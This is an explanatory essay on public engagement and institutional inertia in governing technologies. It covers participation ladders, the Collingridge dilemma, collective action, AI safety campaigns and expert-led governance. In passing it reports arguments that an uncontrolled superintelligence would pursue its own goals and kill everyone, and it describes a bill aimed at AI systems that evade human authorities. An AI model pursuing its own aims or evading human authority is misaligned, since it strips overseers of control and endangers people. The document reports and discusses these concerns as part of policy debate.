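# Public engagement in governing transformative technology, and the role of institutional inertia

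## What public engagement and institutional inertia are

Public engagement in governing technology is any way people outside government take part in decisions about a technology or put pressure on those who make the decisions. Examples include voting for a ballot measure on nuclear power, avoiding genetically modified food, refusing as an engineer to work on a weapon, and speaking at a hearing on a data centre. Institutional inertia is the tendency of laws, agencies, firms and legislatures to stay the same after conditions or preferences have changed. People outside government often engage to overcome this inertia, and whatever they win then becomes hard to change too. Both matter most for transformative technologies such as nuclear fission, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence, whose effects reach well beyond the people who build or buy them.

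Mobilisation is engagement through pressure, such as protests, petitions, boycotts, campaigns and voting on the issue. Deliberation is engagement through informed discussion, in which a group of people hears evidence, debates it and makes recommendations. The best-known example is the citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery to reflect the population.

### Forms and levels of engagement

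*A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) lists more than a hundred named methods, from hotlines to citizens' juries, and groups them by the direction in which information flows between the public and the sponsor, the body that commissions the exercise. In public communication, the sponsor informs the public and seeks no reply, as when a health ministry issues a leaflet on a new vaccine. In public consultation, people answer the sponsor's questions without any formal dialogue, so the sponsor collects opinions they already held. Public participation, in the paper's narrow sense, requires an exchange between the public and the sponsor, usually in a group, which can change minds on both sides.

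Consultation can fall far short of participation. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes surveys from American anti-poverty programmes in which poor mothers repeatedly said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most had answered without knowing their options, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was one. An opinion poll on an unfamiliar technology has the same weakness.

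Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, focused more on power than on information. She defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power" and ranked it on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power people get. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may listen, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens can bargain with officials or outvote them only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

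Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow driverless taxis on its streets. Manipulation would be a board of residents, chosen by the taxi company, that exists only to endorse the launch. Therapy would be a session to help objectors with their fear of robots while the city approves the permit unchanged.

Practitioners often use a gentler scheme. IAP2 (2022), the International Association for Public Participation, divides engagement into five levels and attaches to each a promise from the organiser to the public. Applied to the taxis, with the roughly corresponding rung of Arnstein's ladder alongside, the levels look like this:

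| Level | Promise to the public | What the city would do | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The organiser will keep people informed | Publish the routes, the safety record and the launch date | Informing |
| Consult | It will also listen, and explain how comments influenced the decision | Invite written comments on a draft permit | Consultation |
| Involve | It will reflect people's concerns directly in the options it develops | Hold workshops with cyclists, blind residents and cab drivers while planners are still drafting | Placation |
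| Collaborate | It will build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | Write the permit conditions jointly with a residents' panel | Partnership |
| Empower | It will do what the public decides | Hold a binding referendum | Delegated power or citizen control |

Arnstein treats higher levels of participation as better, while IAP2 holds that different levels are legitimate depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how much people care about the decision. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, finds this split in most such schemes. Some rank forms of participation by legitimacy, while others sort them by design and leave out the politics behind the designs. IAP2's Spectrum also leaves out Arnstein's two bottom rungs. Landscape Partnership's guide to it, *Spectrum of Public Participation*, warns that the Spectrum shows participation only at its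 most constructive and does not consider what happens when an organiser breaks the promise.

Some of Arnstein's cases suggest that the formal level of an exercise is a poor guide to its influence. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents' representatives spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds, with four planned for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the black half. Several black representatives objected. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. In Denver, planners only consulted residents, who they thought needed "consumer education" because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents answered that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the city dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. Arnstein conceded that her ladder might need 150 rungs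 to cover real programmes. *Maximising the policy impact of PE* (2014) found researchers widely agreed that credible evidence was lacking on whether such exercises change science and technology policy.

### Facts and dialogue

An organiser's choice of level depends partly on what they think is wrong with public opinion. According to the "deficit model", people resist a technology because they lack the facts, and the remedy is to supply those facts. Critics often trace the model to a 1985 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, though Nerlich (2017) asked who had actually held this view and what evidence critics had for attributing it to them.

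Official language in Britain changed in 2000, when a House of Lords committee identified a crisis of trust in science. The following year, Lord Jenkin told the House that the "top-down, one-way concept" of public understanding had to give way to listening as well as informing (Hansard, 2001). Practice seems to have changed less. Trench doubts that any large-scale shift to dialogue took place (*Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*). Two decades after the Lords report, experts were still complaining that the research world ignored its recommendations (Research Professional News, *Twenty years after influential Lords report*).

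The deficit model has some empirical support. Using a 2018 survey, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found that people who know more about science view it more favourably in all but one of 144 countries. But this is a correlation, and it concerns science in general. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* notes that the link often weakens or reverses on contentious subjects.

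AI may be one of the technologies that people support less as they learn more about it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who understand AI less are typically more receptive to it. Differences in how capable, ethical or threatening people thought AI was did not explain the result, but people with less understanding were more likely to see AI as magical. If understanding AI makes it seem less magical, teaching the public about it could reduce enthusiasm, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. Well-informed people can still object to a technology, because knowing its accident rate does not settle who should bear the risk.

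### Three routes from the public to a technology

Rowe and Frewer, Arnstein and IAP2 mostly describe exercises that somebody organises. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), report a common criticism that such "invited" engagement stays at the margins and can reinforce the existing course, while the important commitments are made elsewhere. Much of what people do about technology is uninvited, and it can take effect through government, firms or researchers.

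People can engage through government by voting for candidates, commenting on draft regulations and, in some places, voting on the technology itself. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a nuclear power station that the country had already finished building at Zwentendorf, and the plant never started up.

Even without a law, customers can put pressure on a firm by refusing to buy its product, and staff can do so by refusing to do the work. Refusal by staff hurts a firm most where skilled people are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google chose not to renew it. Because no law requires such a concession, the firm can later withdraw it.

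The route through researchers depends on funding and on norms, the shared sense of what scientists should not do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that research is unusually easy to control. Public funders can attach conditions or suspend a line of work, as the US government did with experiments to make highly lethal flu viruses spread between mammals. Their decisions also influence privately funded scientists, and specialists form networks small enough to debate risks among themselves. Outsiders seldom join those debates, and they influence research mostly through what scientists and funders believe the public will tolerate.

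Opinions have little effect through any of these routes until someone acts on them. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from their opinion on it. Two voters may both tell a poll that they want to stop the police using facial recognition, though only one of them would change parties over it. A trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or injustice that suddenly draws attention to an issue, can raise its salience even where opinions hardly change.

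### Inertia and deliberate choice

Munck af Rosenschöld, Rozema and Frye-Levine (2014), in *Institutional Inertia and Climate Change*, describe institutional inertia as the "stickiness" of institutions, and suggest that it is close to a defining trait because institutions embody stability and predictability. They trace it to costs, uncertainty, power, legitimacy and path dependence, in which early steps make it harder to change course later. In climate policy, however, they treat inertia as an inability to respond in time. This presupposes that a response was due, which is easy to defend for climate change but much harder for a technology whose dangers are still in dispute. Anyone who makes the same assumption about such a technology will end up treating every refusal to regulate it as inertia.

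A better test is whether the institution made a decision. A legislature that takes up a bill on gene editing, hears witnesses and votes it down is not inert, even if the vote was a mistake. If most members would pass the bill but it fails because a committee chair never schedules it, the legislature is inert. The committee is then a veto point, a stage at which one actor can stop a change. The test is imperfect because the chair chose deliberately, and what looks like inertia in the whole body may be strategy by one of its members. Inertia can favour a technology by leaving a new product unregulated, or hinder it by keeping an old restriction in force long after the danger that justified it has gone.

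Individual inertia is a person's tendency to keep things as they are, or not to act, even when they favour change. An example is someone who wants her pension fund out of arms manufacturers but never fills in the form. Inertia differs from a deliberate choice, such as that of someone who weighs a protest against a free Saturday and stays at home. An observer can find it hard to tell these two people apart, or to distinguish them from someone who agrees with the cause but has never cared much about it.

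### The problem of timing

Even an institution with no inertia would have trouble knowing when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it. Once the harms are plain, in the words that Genus and Stirling quote, "control has become costly and slow". By then people have built factories and formed habits around the technology, and many have an interest in keeping it. For example, carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators began to limit their emissions.

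The Collingridge dilemma is a particular problem for public engagement. The harms that would lead people to protest are not yet visible when their demands would be easiest to meet, and by the time a trigger event occurs, opposing interests have organised. Advocates of "upstream" engagement therefore want to involve people early, although many have no settled view at that stage. Collingridge offered remedies that would let a society correct its mistakes, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma but neglect these remedies.

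The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm by familiar, well-understood means, such as exhaust fumes, which regulators can measure from the start. The dangers of civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators can build in many layers of precaution. The article notes that a few decades without catastrophe may be too short a test of rare disasters. It finds control hardest where scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used, where the danger depends on how people behave with the product, and where one name covers a loose group of different things, such as AI. People arguing about "AI" may be arguing about a dozen technologies with different risks, and a law aimed at "AI" can easily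 regulate the wrong ones.

The "pacing problem" often appears alongside Collingridge's dilemma but is a separate difficulty. The dilemma concerns what people know and can change at different stages of one technology's life, while the pacing problem concerns the relative speed of technology and law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technologies develop ever faster while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. A legislature can therefore fall further behind because technology has sped up, even if the legislature has not become more inert.

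### Four positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about how much say the public should have. Advocates of mobilisation hold that institutions seldom act on a powerful technology until enough people press them, so the public should press. Those who want experts to lead answer that the questions are too technical, and mistakes too harmful, for mass pressure to decide, and that the public should have its say through elections. Supporters of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies trust ordinary people's judgement, provided they first have time, evidence and a chance to hear one another's arguments. Opponents of giving the public more power to block or delay technologies think that societies already do this to too many useful ones, and that more ways to object would make the problem worse.

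The camps disagree about whether inertia arises because organised interests block change, because change is difficult and uncertain, or because most people do not much want it. They also disagree about whether public pressure has counterfactual influence, the difference between the probability of an outcome with the pressure and its probability without it. Where pressure did change the outcome, they disagree about whether the change was for the better. They also dispute how far the experience of reactors, crops and chemicals applies to AI.

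## The case for mobilising the public

Advocates of mobilising the public argue that a powerful technology can make a few firms and their investors very rich, while its risks fall on millions of people. The firms and investors already employ lobbyists, but most of the people at risk have never met and belong to no organisation. Advocates conclude that a government will not intervene until enough of those people make inaction politically damaging.

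### Why the many lose to the few

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups seldom organise, even when all their members want the same thing, unless something compels members to contribute or rewards those who do. A safer technology, for example, protects everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about, so each person has a reason to "free ride" and leave the work to others. Small groups organise more easily, because a single member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort.

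Suppose a safety rule is worth £100 to each of ten million people and would cost five firms £40 million each. A citizen who writes to her MP might raise the rule's chance of passing by one in ten million, so her letter is worth a thousandth of a penny to her, far less than the price of a stamp. A firm that cuts the chance by five percentage points saves £2 million on average, so it can profitably spend £1 million on lobbying to do so. The rule may well fail even though its benefits are five times its costs.

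Campaigners on AI explain the lack of regulation in much the same way. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes, two organisers from the campaign group PauseAI, imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it and does nothing. To act, she would have to fight an industry her government is courting, and her constituents write to her about other things. They report that a real MEP, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

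The argument for mobilising people over AI has five premises, and each depends on different evidence:

1. A few organised firms gain from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, while the risks fall on a large and unorganised public. The protests over data centres are a test, because some of AI's harms fall heavily on particular towns.
2. Officials respond to whoever presses them, so expert advice alone will not move them. This depends on why institutions are slow. If the main cause is honest uncertainty about the technology, pressure may be the wrong remedy.
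3. Visible public pressure can change what officials do. The evidence comes from earlier campaigns, such as those over nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and from studies of how far policy follows opinion.
4. Campaigners can persuade enough people to act, despite free riding, before the most dangerous systems arrive. Research on individual inertia bears on this, as do the results of the AI campaigns so far.
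5. Governments under pressure will choose better policies than they would have chosen without it. Europe's resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops and Germany's exit from nuclear power are the hardest cases for this premise.

Premise 1 fits some dangers better than others. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes towns whose residents face higher utility bills and water stress from data centres. Olson's theory predicts that these residents will organise more readily than the general public, since they are fewer and each has more to lose, and they are organising in a growing number of countries. Organising has not always been enough, though. IHRB reports that residents are often consulted but seldom feel heard.

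Human extinction fits the premise badly for the opposite reason, which is that it would also kill the firms' owners. Da Rui and Fournes explain the firms' behaviour as a race in which each company or country expects its rivals to carry on if it stops alone, so all of them keep going even if they would all prefer to stop. Organising the public in one country would therefore solve only part of the problem, which is why most of the campaigns want an international agreement.

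### The campaigns and their demands

People worried about extreme risks from AI used to work mostly behind the scenes, in AI companies, think tanks and government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some have since turned to protests, hunger strikes and highly visible campaigns.

The best-known demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including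 five Nobel laureates and public figures from left and right, and the statement's website later showed 71,390. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the demand and 5% support for the status quo. The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" of the opposition, so that people who worry privately learn how many others do too.

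In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers cannot control what goals AI trained by present methods will have, and that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone while pursuing its own aims. They want an international treaty to ban further progress towards superintelligence and monitor large computing clusters. The book's website invited readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same pledge. This condition addresses free riding, because nobody has to march until the crowd is large enough to matter.

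PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for something broader, a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The halt could come through a treaty, or through pressure on the very few companies that design and make advanced AI chips and the machines that print them. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, has national groups in more than 15 countries and receives about 200 new volunteer applications each month. In February 2026 it helped organise a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices. It marched in London again on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds.

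ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that began in Britain, concentrates on lawmakers. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* is to draft policies against superintelligence, then explain them to every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a position. By March 2026, its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers, and it says about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign (ControlAI, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft ban on superintelligence in Parliament in September, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

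In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The following month, a new organisation, Irreplaceable, led a walkout to "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named partners from outside AI safety, such as National Nurses United and the Women's March, and cited the 1982 nuclear freeze campaign as its model. People rallied in 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted only about two dozen outside OpenAI's office.

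### How the campaigners expect pressure to work

Da Rui and Fournes want first to raise the salience of AI. They borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians notice a movement when it shows worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a clumsy letter from a voter still helps, because experts supply the argument and the letter shows that somebody took the trouble to write. PauseAI offers supporters a tool that sends a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Making emails easier to send brings in more people, but each email is then weaker evidence of how much its sender cares.

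Visible concern should then attract elite allies. Da Rui and Fournes compare a politician to a fund manager, who keeps his clients if he loses money when everyone else does, but not if he loses it alone. A politician who speaks about extinction before her colleagues do takes the same risk, and each new supporter reduces it for the next. ControlAI relies on this effect when it asks lawmakers to sign a public statement after a briefing. More than 125 British parliamentarians had joined its coalition by the time one of them argued for a ban in PoliticsHome.

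ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about what keeps politicians from acting. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour set out ControlAI's view that the main obstacle is ignorance, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker over. The PauseAI organisers think a conversation may persuade a lawmaker and still change nothing. ControlAI's results so far fit either view, since signing a statement is much easier for a politician than fighting for a law. They would also fit a third explanation, that many signatories are not convinced enough to do more.

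Campaigners also want an organisation in place before a trigger event. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by the protest researchers Social Change Lab for Waging Nonviolence, argues that such events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as the Chernobyl disaster did for opponents of nuclear power. One of its AI examples gets the order of events wrong. It says that activists forced San Francisco to ban facial recognition by rallying around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, but police did not arrest Williams until January 2020. The ban shows that campaigners can win without such an event.

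PauseAI has built a rapid-response system, which it first used when the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos. Its British branch has a larger ambition, and *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which an AI disaster frightens millions of people, a million of them march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. The branch says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter replied that half of the 300 marchers in February had come with another group, Pull the Plug, and that the number marching specifically for a pause had grown from about 20 to about 150 in two and a half years, with no clear exponential trend.

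The November march supports the branch's optimism if Mills's figure is right, since doubling every seven months from 300 people would have produced only about 700. But a million marchers would still be ten doublings away, or nearly six years at that rate, so the scenario depends heavily on the disaster. The same commenter estimated the scenario's probability at about 0.5% by multiplying three guesses, a 50% chance that growth continues, a 10% chance of a large enough shock and a 10% chance that the government responds. The commenter also asked how likely a march of that size would be without PauseAI, which matters for any claim that the group made a difference.

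Finally, the campaign has to turn attention into a specific demand. Miotti and colleagues consider a vague dislike of AI insufficient and sometimes harmful, because politicians can satisfy it with half-measures. Keeping a growing movement to one demand is hard. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI, and some protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about water.

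Even the bans differ in what they would forbid. Sobel's bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could plausibly apply those words to models already on sale, which fall well short of the superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's statement.

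### The radical flank effect

Most movements contain a moderate group and a more extreme one, and the extreme group's behaviour can change how people see the moderates. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison and negative if the extremists discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines, who popularised the term, found in the 1980s that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had grown as other black activists became more militant.

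Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants read about a second group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

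*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six earlier experiments, found that people gave less support to movements whose members blocked roads or vandalised property. This is compatible with the previous result, because a moderate group can gain support when people compare it with a disruptive group, even if the disruptive group loses support. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with the moderate Friends of the Earth. This was a correlation, and none of the studies measured whether any government changed its policy.

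In these experiments, an extreme demand without extreme tactics did little for the moderates, which undercuts some AI advocates' hope that calling for a total ban will make ordinary regulation look moderate. PauseAI rejects the extreme tactics that did help them. Da Rui and Fournes say a movement needs some "rebels" to force an issue onto the agenda, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, and think an association with violence could be catastrophic for their cause. Their caution seems reasonable. Few people could name a moderate AI campaign, so an attack might shape the public's view of the whole movement before people had anything to compare it with.

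### A small movement against a rich industry

One objection is that the campaigns are far too small. PauseAI's spending over three years is tiny by the standards of American politics, where Miotti and colleagues estimate that a high-profile issue can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They reply that extinction is unusual as an issue because almost nobody favours it, so campaigners need not outspend an opposing side. They put ControlAI's chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million.

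Those odds come from people who are asking for the money, and the reasoning behind them has a gap, because people can oppose a ban without favouring extinction. They may doubt the danger, or fear a rival country more. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said in the week the American bill appeared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares many of the sponsors' worries, praised them but wanted "a more measured approach".

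*Go Mobilize* describes how protests against GM crops helped bring about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, although the biotechnology industry had probably put more into lobbying than AI companies had when the study appeared. It warns that AI companies could soon catch up.

PauseAI's British branch hopes to compete through numbers instead of money, with about 20 volunteers in every constituency who write to their MP and attend meetings. Its model is the American sugar industry, and it quotes a politician who got calls for five weeks from people who made pumps or boxes for sugar producers. Those callers thought they were about to lose their jobs. In Olson's theory, this kind of concentrated personal stake makes people organise, but most people who worry about AI do not have one. PauseAI tries to make up for this with friendship and responsibility. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug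 McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants already believed in the cause, and those who took part differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising.

Another objection is that public pressure might work but produce the wrong policy. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that governments see AI as they once saw railways, as a source of wealth and national strength, and will change their minds only if scientists clearly agree that it threatens human existence. Politicians who only want to calm the public may do something popular that doesn't reduce the danger. The PauseAI organisers answer that experts should design the policy while the public gives politicians a reason to adopt it. This works only as long as the public asks for what the experts recommend.

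## The case for leaving the lead to experts

Some people who want stricter rules on powerful technologies doubt that the public will ask for what experts recommend, and think change comes best from specialists who work directly with officials and firms. In 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht applied this view to AI in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, which warned safety advocates that they were summoning spirits they could not control. Transformer reports that he considers AI safety poorly suited to a broad coalition.

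People who hold this view argue that both the dangers and the remedies are technical. A law that makes developers test models for dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody knows which tests reveal them, and the public cannot supply that knowledge. Public anger also tends to focus on visible problems. A town that objects to a data centre's water use may win a better cooling system without any change to the models trained there. Campaigns can make an issue partisan, so that half a legislature opposes a measure because of who supports it. Specialists also fear losing access to government, since a minister who has just faced a hostile crowd may stop taking advice from anyone linked to it.

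### Epistemic communities

The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts influence governments. In *Introduction* (1992), he calls a network of recognised experts an "epistemic community" if its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Members can come from different professions.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they turn to experts for help. The experts may tell them what that interest is, or point out features of the problem that help them work it out. Governments then delegate work to the experts and give them posts in ministries and international bodies, where their ideas become routine. A government persuaded by the experts may also persuade others.

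Nuclear arms control is one of Haas's main examples. In the 1950s several American scientists and strategists concluded that their country could not protect its people in a nuclear war. One was Jerome Wiesner, who had directed the staff of a major government study of defence. They reasoned that neither superpower would gain by attacking if both could survive a first strike and retaliate. A missile shield could upset this balance, because its owner might hope to strike first and then stop the enemy's remaining missiles. The enemy would then build more missiles to get through. They concluded that both countries would be safer if they left their cities exposed. Few voters would have reached this conclusion unaided.

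In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces these ideas from the experts to the American government, the Soviet Union, and then the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives less weight to the experts' shared diagnosis. It argues that the treaty lasted because its supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time, without agreeing on which mattered most. Adler describes the experts as several factions with some common ground, and acknowledges that the peace group SANE sometimes helped them.

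### The Nunn-Lugar programme

A quicker success came during the breakup of the Soviet Union, which had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, met Mikhail Gorbachev days after the failed coup of August 1991 and asked who had controlled the weapons while he was held captive. Gorbachev was evasive. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin then proposed spending defence money on securing the weapons and on humanitarian aid, but had to withdraw the plan because many members of Congress saw it as a gift to an enemy.

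That November Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar on a report called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, then presented it to a larger group of senators over breakfast. Several who had opposed the earlier plan changed their minds, and Congress passed a new version within weeks. Nunn said in a 1995 speech that the report had "an astounding effect". *Case study*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the experts got a hearing easily because the two senators already belonged to a committee on weapons proliferation that brought them together with specialists. The Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, funded the committee.

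Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, treats the failed plan as a rough control for the effect of the research. It is a poor control because Lugar had also joined and brought Republican support. *Politics and the Bomb*, by Kutchesfahani, presents the programme as the work of an epistemic community, but according to Soskis, Kutchesfahani's earlier thesis gives Soviet visitors most of the credit for conveying the urgency. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, though almost certainly not as fast.

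The law's results took longer. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that the programme had done relatively little and had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. Nunn blamed the slow start partly on Congress, which had provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to cut something else to fund the programme. By 2009 the programme had deactivated more than 7,500 warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had long since given up the weapons they inherited.

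Nunn-Lugar shows that a few well-connected experts can change a policy without a mass campaign, even when public opinion might have hindered them. But no industry stood to lose a lot of money if the weapons were dismantled. A study in Haas's own collection suggests that this matters. It looked at economic planning after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from what Haas calls "the political whirl".

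### RAND's four comparisons

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with four earlier technologies. Three themes run through their histories: whether the people involved kept agreeing on norms, whether there were physical objects to control, and whether government and private bodies worked together.

| Technology | Serious risks | Hard to enter the field | Controllable physical assets | What happened |
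|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | States made the rules, and only ten have ever acquired weapons |
| Internet | Few at first | Less so over time | Yes | The US government funded early work, then handed control to private bodies |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Agreement collapsed and US export controls failed |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | A voluntary pause held in the 1970s, but scientists later split over a pause on editing embryos |

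Vermeer thinks the way to govern AI depends on how dangerous it is and what it takes to build. If dangerous AI requires huge resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, he thinks an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers an approach closer to the one used for genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers settle on rules. AI that poses little risk could be left largely to private standards bodies, as the internet was.

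Genetic engineering also shows the limits of expert leadership. The researchers who paused their work before the 1975 Asilomar conference were a small group discussing a narrow question of laboratory safety. Editing human embryos involved more people, more money and an ethical dispute that no laboratory result could settle. After a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, it emerged that other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

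Vermeer found no consensus among AI researchers about the risks, and judged that a moratorium without one was "unlikely to succeed". This disagreement is also a problem for people who want experts to lead, because a government that asks them will get conflicting answers. He allowed that an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might improve a moratorium's chances, if trusted organisations were there to broker an agreement.

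### Pointing officials to the scientists

The commenter who compared AI to railways was responding to a study of past protests by Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests. The commenter wanted governments to permit most specialised AI but prevent anyone, anywhere, from building a system that could kill everyone. The commenter feared that officials trying to satisfy the public would hear only that people disliked a hugely useful technology. The commenter therefore argued that activists should tell politicians to listen to the scientists, and should avoid exaggerated claims, which AI companies could refute and so look like the scientific side.

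Harrison replied that it depends on what the public's concerns are. He also asked why, if officials can tell loud voices from real scientists, they had adopted the restrictions on GM crops and nuclear power that the commenter considered harmful. The question exposes a contradiction, but it also implies that officials sometimes follow the loudest voices, which does little to reassure anyone worried about bad policy. Harrison agreed that scientific advice was necessary in the case of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and added that the public had mobilised too. The commenter accepted that mobilisation helps if it starts from a scientific consensus and directs officials back to it.

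*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in widely differing political and economic settings strongly support regulating AI. They tend to favor safety over innovation, public authority over self-regulation, and international rules over national ones. Many safety specialists would share all these preferences. But the preferences are general, and they vary with how AI is used. An official who knows that voters want international rules still has to ask a specialist what the rules should contain.

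### Whether campaigning would make AI partisan

Climate change is the usual warning of how an issue can become partisan. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 2008 both main presidential candidates supported a cap on emissions. But voters were already dividing when the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap looked at Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, which showed a widening gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views on climate change. More educated Democrats tended to be more concerned, but among Republicans this link was weaker or even reversed, so more information alone was unlikely to close the gap.

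Politicians seem to have done much of the damage. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed American news coverage and found that Republican doubts about climate change tended to grow after the news carried more messages from Democratic politicians. This suggests that campaigners should worry more about which politicians adopt their cause than about how many people march. Expert leadership did not protect the issue either. The parties split over climate change even though governments had already set up a large scientific panel on it in 1988.

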